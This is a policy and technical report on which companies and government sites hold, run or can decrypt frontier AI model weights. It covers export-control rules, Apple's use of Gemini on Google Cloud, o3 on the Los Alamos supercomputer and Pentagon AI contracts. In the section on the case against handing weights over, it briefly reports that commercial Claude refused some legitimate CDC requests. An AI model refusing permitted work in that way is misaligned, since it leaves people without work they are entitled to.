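US export law distinguishes between holding an encrypted file and being able to read it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and technical information, has applied this distinction since 2016. When weights are under export control, the distinction determines whether a developer needs a licence to put them in a foreign data centre. BIS first listed the weights of the most capable closed models as controlled technology in January 2025, and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

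Sending or storing encrypted information abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions in section 734.18 of BIS's regulations, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. The information must be unclassified. It must be encrypted end to end, meaning that it is never readable between the sender's and the recipient's secure systems and no third party receives the means of decryption. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective. The sender must not intentionally store the information in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

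By contrast, section 734.19 requires the same permission for sending what BIS calls access information, such as decryption keys, network access codes and passwords, as for sending the controlled information itself, if the sender knows that the result would be an unauthorized release. BIS says that anyone who uses such a key to release the information, even to themselves, also needs permission. According to Galbraith and Weinberg's *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys* (2025), the section also covers software licence keys, which let someone use software or hardware or renew an existing licence to use it. A foreign host could therefore receive encrypted weights without a licence, but sending it the decryption key might require one.

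Storing weights abroad satisfies the rule fairly easily. The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so a developer can send encrypted weights to disks it rents in a foreign data centre. As long as the host has no key, its ability to copy the files does not count as an export.

A running model is harder to fit within section 734.18, because its weights are readable in the memory of a machine abroad. The section covers sending, taking and storing information but does not mention computing with it. The developer's best argument comes from a set of questions and answers, BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It states that a company may send properly encrypted technology to an American employee in Britain without making an export, although the employee presumably decrypts it to read it. BIS also allows decryption inside the recipient's security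 boundary, provided the boundary does not cross a national border. A developer could argue that its locked servers in a foreign data center are such a boundary and that only its American staff can log in to them.

The argument is weaker if the host's technicians could read the memory, but BIS does not treat access to equipment as a release in itself. In an answer about foreign nationals in the United States, it wrote that what matters is whether anyone has actually received the technology. A technician who could tamper with a server but has not done so has received nothing. Moreover, the developer needs permission to send the key only if it knows that a release would follow, and in export law knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that it would. The TEE.fail study alone would probably not give the developer that knowledge, but signs that a particular host had opened its servers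 might.

Confidential computing improves the developer's case, because the key goes to an enclave and not to the host. But if the key is in the host's own key management service, a third party arguably has the means of decryption, and the end-to-end condition would not be met. BIS also makes exporters responsible for choosing encryption that works in their circumstances. If the weights must be kept from the company that owns the servers, a developer would find it hard to defend memory encryption that a €50 device can defeat.

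If a foreign cloud company runs the model, the way Amazon does on Bedrock, the exemption does not help. The company's systems need the decryption key, and giving them the key requires the same permission as sending the readable weights. An American cloud company with data centres abroad would avoid this requirement only if its foreign staff could not read the weights. BIS gives the example of a British employee opening files on a server in the United States, which counts as a release and needs the same permission as an export to Britain.

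## Apple and Google: licensed Gemini models and who can run them

Apple licenses the technology behind Google's Gemini models, and Google hosts the most capable model Apple has built with it. Microsoft, by contrast, hosts models that it licenses from OpenAI.

### What the two companies have announced

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on January 12, 2026, which AppleInsider quoted from a Google post. According to the statement, the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". These models power Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers. Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too complex for a phone.

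The statement is good evidence that Apple has some legal right to Gemini, because Apple could hardly announce products built on Google's private models without Google's permission. It is much weaker evidence of what that right covers. Neither company has published the contract or confirmed the reported price of $1 billion a year. The phrase "based on" could mean that Apple trained a copy of Gemini further, or that it trained new models on Gemini's answers.

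At its developer conference in June, Apple introduced five models and described where each one runs.

| Model | Where it runs | Size Apple has published |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Customers' devices | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Customers' more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | None |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | None |
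| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia accelerators in Google Cloud | None |

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that Apple had built the first four for its own chips, trained them on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He said only that Cloud Pro's quality was "similar" to that of Google's frontier models, a comparison also reported in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, which rules out the ordinary Gemini but not a version made for Apple. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) described a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters,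 a figure Apple has not confirmed.

Apple also wrote that all five models had a "common initial foundation", and that it did the pre-training, the first stage of training, on cloud TPUs. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, which most customers rent in Google's data centres. Google therefore probably had custody of early versions of all five models, including those that now run only on Apple's hardware. Apple did not explain what the foundation was. A 3-billion-parameter phone model and a large server model cannot have the same weights, so the foundation may have been a larger parent model or just shared data and methods.

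### What The Information reported

In March 2026, between the two announcements, the technology news site The Information reported that Apple had a much broader right. According to the passage quoted by Gruber (2026), Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and could use it to make smaller models, a process called distillation. Some of these models would be small enough for a phone. The report cited one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, a summary of the same report, added that Apple could edit Gemini to change how it responds, and that this had caused some trouble because Google had tuned the model for chatbots and coding.

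The grammar suggests that "its own" refers to Apple's data centres. If so, Google delivered a complete frontier model, and Apple has both custody of it and operational access. If the data centres are Google's, Apple's engineers may only be using Gemini on Google's machines, with unusual freedom to adjust it.

Apple's June announcements confirmed the reported distillation but not the reported copy of Gemini. Distillation does not require a copy, since anyone who can query a model can collect its outputs. Cloud Pro's location slightly suggests that Apple did not already have Gemini running in its own buildings, because it would then have had less reason to put its most capable model in Google's. But Apple also wanted Nvidia's latest chips, and the analyst Jason Andersen told Fierce Network that cost and the need to work closely with Gemini probably played a part. One anonymous source and an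 ambiguous phrase are not enough to confirm that Apple holds Gemini's weights.

### How Private Cloud Compute works on Google's machines

Cloud Pro is the only one of the five models that Apple runs outside its own data centres and its customers' devices. Google owns the machines, which contain Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, and Titan, a Google security chip that checks how each machine starts up. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple can add entries to the ledger but cannot alter old ones unnoticed, so a machine that Google added without Apple's knowledge should not match any entry.

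Apple approves the software and also checks the host software, the layer beneath the protected virtual machines. Most users of confidential computing treat this layer as untrusted. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, who work at Google, report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Apple and Google wrote a version of it together and made it open source. Apple has promised to publish all the compiled programs that run on these servers so that researchers can look for code that leaks data.

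Before sending a request that needs Cloud Pro, the phone checks the servers. Each server sends an attestation of the software it is running, which the phone compares with a public log of releases. The phone accepts only software that Apple has signed. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) adds that requests pass through relays run by other companies, making it hard for Apple to link them to a person. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can decrypt it. Those servers keep their keys in a separate protected virtual machine that outside data cannot reach, and they discard the request after answering it.

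The phone, in effect, controls who gets the key to a user's request. Google's staff can carry the encrypted request across their network and repair the machines, but they should not be able to read it. Apple's rule of "no privileged runtime access", which also applies to its own staff, means that the servers have no administrator login or debugging tool that could expose users' data. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla wrote that Google's platform meets this rule. The agreement also bars Google from training on Apple customers' queries, according to 9to5Mac.

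These protections have to work against Google itself, whose staff could open the servers and attempt attacks like those of 2025 on Intel's TDX. Apple wrote that it does not rely solely on confidential computing, and that components able to leak user data must pass checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. How much this helps against Google depends on which vendors are used. If they are Intel and Google, a dishonest Google would have to defeat only Intel's check. If they are Intel and Nvidia, it would have to defeat both checks, and the hardware ledger might also reveal an attestation borrowed from another computer.

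InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quoted a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, Google would have only encrypted requests to hand over. A government might instead order Google to help tamper with the servers, and protection would then depend on the strength of the hardware checks.

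Most of the evidence for these protections comes from the companies that built them. In June Apple wrote that it would phase in the full set over a summer preview. Ernst & Young audited Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), but the report covers the year to April 30, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Apple also pays outsiders to find flaws. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August that one researcher earned $150,000 for a flaw in a server's startup checks that let him divert data about AI requests to his own machine.

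### Protecting requests is not the same as protecting weights

Apple's guarantees are about users' data, but some of them also help protect the weights. Copying a model is harder when the server has no administrator login, and public software makes it harder to hide code that sends the model out. Other guarantees do not protect the weights. A server can delete a request after a few seconds, but it has to keep the model for as long as it answers requests. Apple also designed PCC so that an attacker cannot steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server, but someone who wants the weights does not need to do that, because every server that runs Cloud Pro has all or part of the same model.

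The phone's check does not protect the weights either. It stops a request from reaching an unapproved server, but the model files may already be on that server's disks. Apple would need its own key server for the model to protect the files in the same way, and it has not said whether it has one. If the key is in Google's key management service instead, Google's systems might be able to decrypt the model outside PCC without breaking any promise to users. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a revised contents list for Apple's PCC security guide. The list has entries on requests, hardware, software releases and attacks, but none specifically on keeping weights secret.

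Apple may have little reason to hide Cloud Pro's weights from Google. Unlike SpaceX, Google would gain little from its tenant's model, because it already owns Gemini and Cloud Pro is probably no better. It would mostly learn how Apple trained the model and for which tasks. Google also has its own reasons to guard the weights, since both companies would lose if an outsider stole them. Their interests differ more over users' data, which may explain why Apple built its guarantees around that.

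The table sorts each company's exposure by model and place. The row for Gemini in Apple's data centres depends entirely on The Information's report.

| Model and place | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google's data centres | Legal right, but its scope is unpublished. No custody. Operational access only if Apple administers servers there. | Owner, with custody and operational access. |
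| Gemini in Apple's data centres (reported) | Legal right, custody and operational access. | Owner, with no custody or operational access. |
| AFM 3 Cloud and the image model on Apple's servers | Legal right, custody and operational access. | No custody or operational access. Any legal right is unpublished. |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google Cloud | Legal right and operational access. No custody. | Custody. No operational access if PCC works as described and Google does not hold the model's key. Any legal right to Apple's version is unpublished. |
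| AFM 3 Core models on customers' devices | Legal right. The customers have custody. | No custody or operational access. Any legal right is unpublished. |

Apple has operational access to Cloud Pro because its software decides when the model runs and for what purpose, even if no Apple employee can log in. Amazon is in a similar position with the models on Bedrock, except that it also owns the data centers. Google now hosts a model derived from its own. The technology may never have left Google's premises, because if Apple did the pre-training there, the weights moved from one group of Google machines to another.

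### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A language model works by giving every possible next token a probability. Suppose that the teacher gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A common measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's, and adds up the results:

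0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink this number, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The developer repeats this over a very large amount of text.

A developer can train a student on only the teacher's written answers, but the student learns less from each one, because the text shows which token the teacher chose and not how likely the others were. Including the teacher's written reasoning helps. According to MacRumors' account of the March report, Apple collects both answers and reasoning from Gemini. Training on this text teaches the student to produce similar text, but the student may calculate it quite differently, so MacRumors goes too far in concluding that the student learns Gemini's "internal computations". Some other forms of distillation train the student to match the teacher's intermediate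 results, and for those the developer must either run the teacher or get the results from the teacher's owner.

Apple could therefore have made everything it described in June without holding Gemini's weights. The right to distil is still valuable, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. If Google ended the agreement, it could stop Apple from querying Gemini, but the distilled models would keep working on Apple's servers and its customers' phones. Whether Apple would have to delete them depends on the contract, which is unpublished.

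### When a derived model counts as frontier weights

A frontier model that has been fine-tuned, or compressed to use fewer bits per weight, is still a frontier model because it keeps most of the original's abilities and would be almost as useful to a thief. If Cloud Pro began as a copy of a frontier Gemini model, its weights should count as frontier weights, whatever Apple calls it.

A distilled model, by contrast, need not contain any of its teacher's weights, so the better test of whether its weights are frontier weights is how its abilities compare with those of the best models of the same date. If learning from Gemini's answers were enough, AFM 3 Core, a 3-billion-parameter model far less capable than Gemini, would count as frontier weights, and so would the copy on every phone that runs it.

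Outsiders can seldom run this test on a private model, and a model that passes in June may fail by December. A student model tends to do best at the tasks its training examples covered. A model that Apple trained to plan trips and operate apps might match Gemini at those tasks but be far worse at finding security flaws, and that skill matters more to someone deciding how well to guard the model. Ancestry is easier to establish from records, but a rule based on ancestry alone would count millions of phones and overlook a strong model that a company had trained from scratch.

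The public evidence on Cloud Pro's abilities is thin. Subramanya compared it with Gemini at a product launch but gave no figures. In Apple's published tests, the company's own graders compared Cloud Pro with AFM 3 Cloud, another Apple model, and found about a 10 percent improvement in overall satisfaction with text answers and 14 percent in mathematics. These results don't compare Cloud Pro with other companies' models. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five Apple models as distilled from unspecified Gemini models, while Stan's account of a custom Gemini suggests a closer relationship.

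Cloud Pro was probably near the frontier when Apple announced it, since Apple chose it for its hardest tasks and could learn from Google's best models. If so, Apple has operational access to frontier weights, even if The Information was wrong about the copy of Gemini. Google already had such access, so its hosting of Cloud Pro adds a place where a thief could look for frontier weights but doesn't increase the number of companies with access to them.

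## Los Alamos and classified networks: weights inside government sites

Government agencies do their most secret work on networks with no link to the internet. A developer that supplies a model there has to put a complete copy inside and cannot reach it afterwards. The best-known case is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. An iPhone can check one of Google's servers before sending it a request, and a developer can withhold a decryption key from a machine it does not recognize, but both checks need a network connection.

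### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) identified the model as "o1 or another o-series model" and named Microsoft as a partner.

The model was o3, which OpenAI had released to the public in April 2025. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a briefcase has ample room, since all of Kimi K3's weights would fit on one solid-state drive.

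Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3. It did not describe how the weights were delivered, so the claim that they arrived in briefcases depends on Vox's reporting. That reporting is fairly good evidence, because Keating interviewed the head of the laboratory's supercomputing centre, among others.

The date Venado joined the classified network is less certain. On May 8, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the machine was about to move. A June newsletter also described the move as still to come, but it reused wording from January. In its August announcement, the laboratory wrote that the move had happened "earlier this year", while Vox dated it to August. The laboratory's phrase fits a move before August slightly better.

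If Vox has the order right, the weights arrived while Venado was still doing unclassified research. Delivering them by hand also kept the files off every network between OpenAI and New Mexico, which could have been a reason for doing so besides the isolated network.

### Who runs the model

Venado is in the laboratory's own computing complex and has 2,560 accelerators, 160 times as many as the H200 test used to run Kimi K3. Triad National Security, a private company, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The staff who administer the machine therefore work for a contractor.

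Scientists at Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, send questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as people use ChatGPT. They don't need to handle the weights, and only the administrators have operational access to them.

OpenAI kept an advisory role, promising in January a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances. These researchers can object to a project, but the laboratory operates the machine. Neither party has published whether OpenAI may withdraw or replace the model. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system, so OpenAI almost certainly cannot do either from outside. It could ask the laboratory to delete o3, or decline to supply a successor.

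### What isolation takes away

Logging queries, closing accounts and withholding the decryption key all require a message to travel between the developer and the machine.

On an isolated network, staff carry new files in on approved media, and nothing leaves until someone has checked it for secrets. The decryption key has to go in with the weights, or the model could not start, and the site's administrators then control the key. The developer could write an expiry date into the software, but the site sets the machine's clock and could turn it back. The developer also cannot easily retrieve its copy, because a drive that has been connected to a classified computer generally becomes classified too, so it would have to trust the site to destroy the files.

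The best evidence for this loss of control comes from a lawsuit over a different model. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". In a memorandum, the department argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

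Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a parallel case in August, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or view the department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The ban on the two uses was "a purely contractual limit".

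Most of these facts came from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, an interested party. The department had strong reason to rebut him, and it and its contractors held the systems, but it produced no evidence contradicting him and backed away from its claim about secret access. A separate case was still before the appeals court in September. OpenAI is probably in the same position at Los Alamos as Anthropic was at the Pentagon.

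### Government-only cloud regions

Most agencies do not own a machine like Venado. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions that only the US government can use, including some cut off from the internet for secret and top-secret work. Models there work much as they do on Bedrock, but the whole service is inside the isolated network. Agencies send queries, and cleared staff from the cloud company or a defence contractor look after the servers.

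Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that his company was the first frontier AI developer to deploy its models on classified networks (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Both can be true, because Microsoft deployed GPT-4 and OpenAI developed it. A licence can therefore allow another company to install a model in place of its developer.

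According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the department or to a primary defence contractor. The cloud companies and the department then test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. Because Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software, each improvement requires delivering and testing a complete new model.

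In a government-only region, the developer has one indirect way to revoke a model. It could ask the cloud company, which has staff inside the network and a contract with the developer, to withdraw the model. But the cloud company also has a contract with the government, so it would have to side with either the developer or the government.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI will not install models on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those on vehicles or drones) or supply models with the safeguards removed. It runs the safety software itself, including classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag forbidden uses. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and OpenAI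 says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

Under the limit, the military does not get a copy of the weights that it could run on its own hardware, out of reach of OpenAI's staff and software. The weights can still be on a classified network, because the cloud itself is classified. The cloud company, which OpenAI has not named, will have custody of them. The limit is not a general OpenAI policy, since o3 was already on Venado under OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories.

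OpenAI presents the arrangement as stronger than Anthropic's, which relied mainly on usage rules. This is somewhat persuasive, because staff and classifiers inside the network can notice a forbidden use, while Anthropic could not see any use at all. OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device is only partly right. A weapon that must keep working when its radio link fails needs one, but a model in a data centre can direct a weapon that stays connected. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum, although he was writing about a rival that had just won the work.

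The military has less control over a model's refusals when it does not hold the weights. Journalists at The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI replied that this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the signed contract included the wording, the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for fewer refusals, whereas a skilled holder of usable weights could have trained most of them away.

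### Gemini on the customer's own hardware

In a third arrangement, customers install Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud, in their own buildings. One edition works with no connection to Google. Since 2025, Google Distributed Cloud has been able to run Gemini on servers with Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, using confidential computing to encrypt the model and the customer's data in memory.

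In principle, this lets Google hand over a frontier model that the customer can run without being able to read its weights. Isolation makes that restriction harder to enforce, because the key server and its list of accepted software have to be inside the site. Attestation also depends on current records of which chips and firmware are still trustworthy, and someone has to carry those in. Google can set the rules before delivery but cannot change them remotely if a researcher finds a new attack.

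The customer also has years alone with the hardware. TEE.fail was the work of academics, and an intelligence agency has far greater resources. But an American agency that wanted a developer's model might not need to attack anything. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

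The table applies the three kinds of exposure to each arrangement. It assumes that a government-only region is on the cloud company's premises. If the region is inside a government compound, the agency shares custody.

| Arrangement | Government body | Cloud company or contractor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Legal right, custody and operational access, all through Triad | No known access; Microsoft's part in the installation is unpublished | Owner, with no custody and probably no operational access |
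| Claude Gov in a government-only region | Queries only, unless the department runs its own copy | The cloud company has custody. Whichever company administers the servers has operational access. | Owner, with no custody or operational access |
| OpenAI's models under the 2026 agreement | Queries only | The unnamed cloud company has custody and probably operational access | Owner; has operational access if its cleared staff administer the model's servers |
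| Gemini on isolated Google Distributed Cloud | Legal right and custody. Operational access if its staff run the system, though encrypted memory should stop them copying the weights. | Operational access if a contractor runs the system | Google is the owner and has operational access only if its own staff run the system |

### The case for handing weights over

The simplest reason to keep the weights inside a classified network is secrecy. Los Alamos wants the model to analyse data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, and even a question about that data could reveal something about a weapon. It could not send such questions to an outside service, so it can only use a model that runs inside the network.

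The second reason is continuity, which the Anthropic dispute tested. Hegseth's order in February gave the department six months to stop using Claude. On September 10 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some classified systems were therefore still running Claude more than six months after the government blacklisted Anthropic. Anthropic offered to help with the transition, but it could not have switched Claude off.

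A model can remain available and still fall behind its rivals, which is why Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. The press reports of difficulty they cited date from March. Michael's figure is more recent, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to describe the change as a success.

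### The case against

A developer cannot directly fix a model on an isolated network. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic fixed this quickly with its partners. If it had found a dangerous flaw in a model on an isolated network, it could only have warned the site and waited for the staff there to act. This delay matters more as agencies let models carry out tasks without supervision.

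Secret logs also prevent a developer from checking whether a customer is following its terms, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Cleared employees can look at the logs, as OpenAI's are supposed to, but they may not be free to tell their colleagues what they find.

Every site that receives the weights is another place from which someone could steal them. Los Alamos has armed guards and vetted staff, so it is much better protected against burglary than most commercial data centres. Its record with portable storage is less reassuring. In 2000, two hard drives of nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault there and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. If drives holding o3's weights disappeared in the same way, OpenAI would have to rely on the laboratory to notice the loss and report it.

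## How many organizations hold usable frontier weights

Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, has had a copy of o3 since May 2025 and can run it. Triad counted as a holder of frontier weights when the copy arrived, but it does not in December 2026, because newer models are much more capable than o3. A count of holders therefore only makes sense for a named model on a named date. It also depends on what counts as one organization, and on whether the count covers legal rights, custody or operational access.

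### Choosing the model, the date and the unit

Developers sell several models at once, and their partners do not all get the same ones. Google's October 2026 preview of OpenAI models covered GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Anthropic lets Amazon run Fable 5.1 but offers no Fable model on Azure's machines, so Microsoft has custody of some Claude models but not others. The most useful count covers the organizations that hold each developer's strongest model line on sale. Minor versions can count as one model, since last month's version would be nearly as useful to a thief as the current one.

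Companies under one management count as one organization, because the same executives can order any of them to hand over files. AWS and Amazon are therefore one holder, and SpaceX and xAI have been one since February 2026. A takeover can change the count without anyone transferring files. The investor Tunguz wrote in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI cut off Cursor's API access on November 12, after SpaceX bought Cursor, and that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. Cursor only sent queries to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could end its access in a day. If Cursor had held usable weights, the purchase would have put them under SpaceX's control.

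A joint venture whose own staff run the site counts as one organization, and its owners do not count. Triad counts once under this rule. Its members are the research organization Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, none of which administers Venado itself.

A landlord has custody only if it controls who enters the room with the servers. A company that owns chips in someone else's building, as Broadcom does under its lease to Anthropic's subsidiary, has no custody. Selling access to a model does not give a company custody either. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, reported that OpenAI had launched offers on the AWS, Oracle and Google Cloud marketplaces that year, but a marketplace listing shows only who bills the customer. For example, Google's customers can buy a version of Claude that Anthropic runs, as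 Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) explained.

### What each total measures

Let L be the set of organizations with a legal right to the weights, C the set with physical custody, and O the set with operational access. Three totals are useful for different questions.

The union, L ∪ C ∪ O, contains every organization that has legal rights to the weights, physical custody of them or operational access to them. Its size is the number of parties whose contracts, buildings or accounts the developer has to manage. That number is too high as a count of holders, because it includes an investor that never requested the copy it is entitled to and a landlord whose building houses the weights in a locked room.

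The overlap, C ∩ O, contains the organizations that can run the model in their own buildings. These partners would be the hardest for a developer to cut off, since they have both the machines and a way to decrypt the files. Counting only the overlap understates the number of holders because it leaves out every organization that runs the model on rented servers, which may include the developer.

O, the set of organizations with operational access, is the best single measure of who holds usable weights, because an organization that administers the machines can decrypt the model, run it and probably copy it, wherever the machines are. But O leaves out hosts that have custody of the weights and are blocked only by encryption. Such a host would become a holder if it defeated the protections on its own servers, and researchers defeated such protections with cheap equipment in 2025. A careful count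 therefore reports O as the main figure and lists the rest of C, the organizations with custody, separately as possible holders.

### Grading the evidence

Nearly all the public evidence falls into four grades. An entry is *stated* if a party to the arrangement has announced it, and *documented* if technical documentation shows how the arrangement works, as AWS's description of Mantle does for Bedrock. It is *reported* if it depends on press reports, as with the copy of Gemini that Apple may have, and *inferred* if it follows from other facts.

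The low figure includes only stated and documented entries, and the high figure adds reported and inferred entries that are plausible. A general statement counts as evidence about every model it covers, even if it doesn't name the model. For example, OpenAI announced in April that its products would ship first on Azure, which is firm evidence about a model it began to sell later.

The low figure is a minimum because a company can have operational access for years without anyone announcing it. An organization missing from the count may still have access.

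### Published figures

Nobody appears to have published a count of the organizations that hold a particular frontier model. The closest thing is a remark in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that labs like Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models "that only they have the keys to". Literally, that would mean one organization per model. The remark describes the business fairly, because the developer decides who may buy access, but it is wrong about decryption, because Amazon's systems can load OpenAI's models on Bedrock. The article was about an industry alliance for open models, and the phrase was shorthand rather than an estimate.

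Researchers have described why the number of organizations holding usable weights grows, without measuring it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerators' memory, points out that answering queries at scale spreads a model across rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant regions. The same trained weights serve millions of requests, so a thief has a long time to collect them.

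Scher and Thiergart judged that it would be difficult for governments to monitor every running copy of a model, because the monitors would first have to know about every copy. They suggested using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This approach counts data centres, which suits inspection but reveals little about who can use the model, since one building may contain several organizations' machines and one organization may use dozens of buildings.

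RAND's limits for its third security level and Habryka's estimates for Anthropic's hosts are counts of people. They cannot be converted into a number of organizations, because one cloud company may have twenty people with access and another two thousand.

### A full count for OpenAI's Astra

Astra is the strongest model line that OpenAI sells. Google's preview opened with GPT-6 Astra, and by November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. This report counts these versions as one model, and its count is as of December 1, 2026.

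On December 1, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been running on Amazon's Bedrock for less than six months, and listed Astra among those developers can use there. Previously, all the evidence that Astra runs on Bedrock came from Amazon.

Microsoft has published its licence, and under the April terms, new products go to Azure first. It has also told investors that its own chips run OpenAI models. None of these statements mentions Astra, but they cover the models that OpenAI sells. Accepting only statements that name Astra would exclude Microsoft and reduce the low figure for operational access from three to two. That would be too strict, because it would exclude OpenAI's oldest and closest partner while still counting its newest ones.

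Google is the hardest organization to classify. OpenAI announced on October 21 that its models were coming to Google Cloud, which put them on all three major American clouds (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Google began with an invitation-only test. According to EconoTimes, approved customers reach the models through Google's programming interfaces and may not yet use them in finished products. OpenAI wrote that the integration would pair its models with Google's access controls and "high-performance infrastructure", so the weights are probably on Google's machines. Google may already have had custody of OpenAI models under the 2025 supply deal. *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cited CNBC in reporting that OpenAI had said in 2025 that it was using Google Cloud to run ChatGPT and its programming interface.

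It is less clear who administers those machines, so Google's operational access is plausible but unconfirmed. The use of Google's interfaces suggests an arrangement like Bedrock, in which the cloud company runs the model. But Google also sells the version of Claude that Anthropic runs, so OpenAI could have kept control in the same way. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has promised not to train models on business customers' data, but that promise would fit either arrangement.

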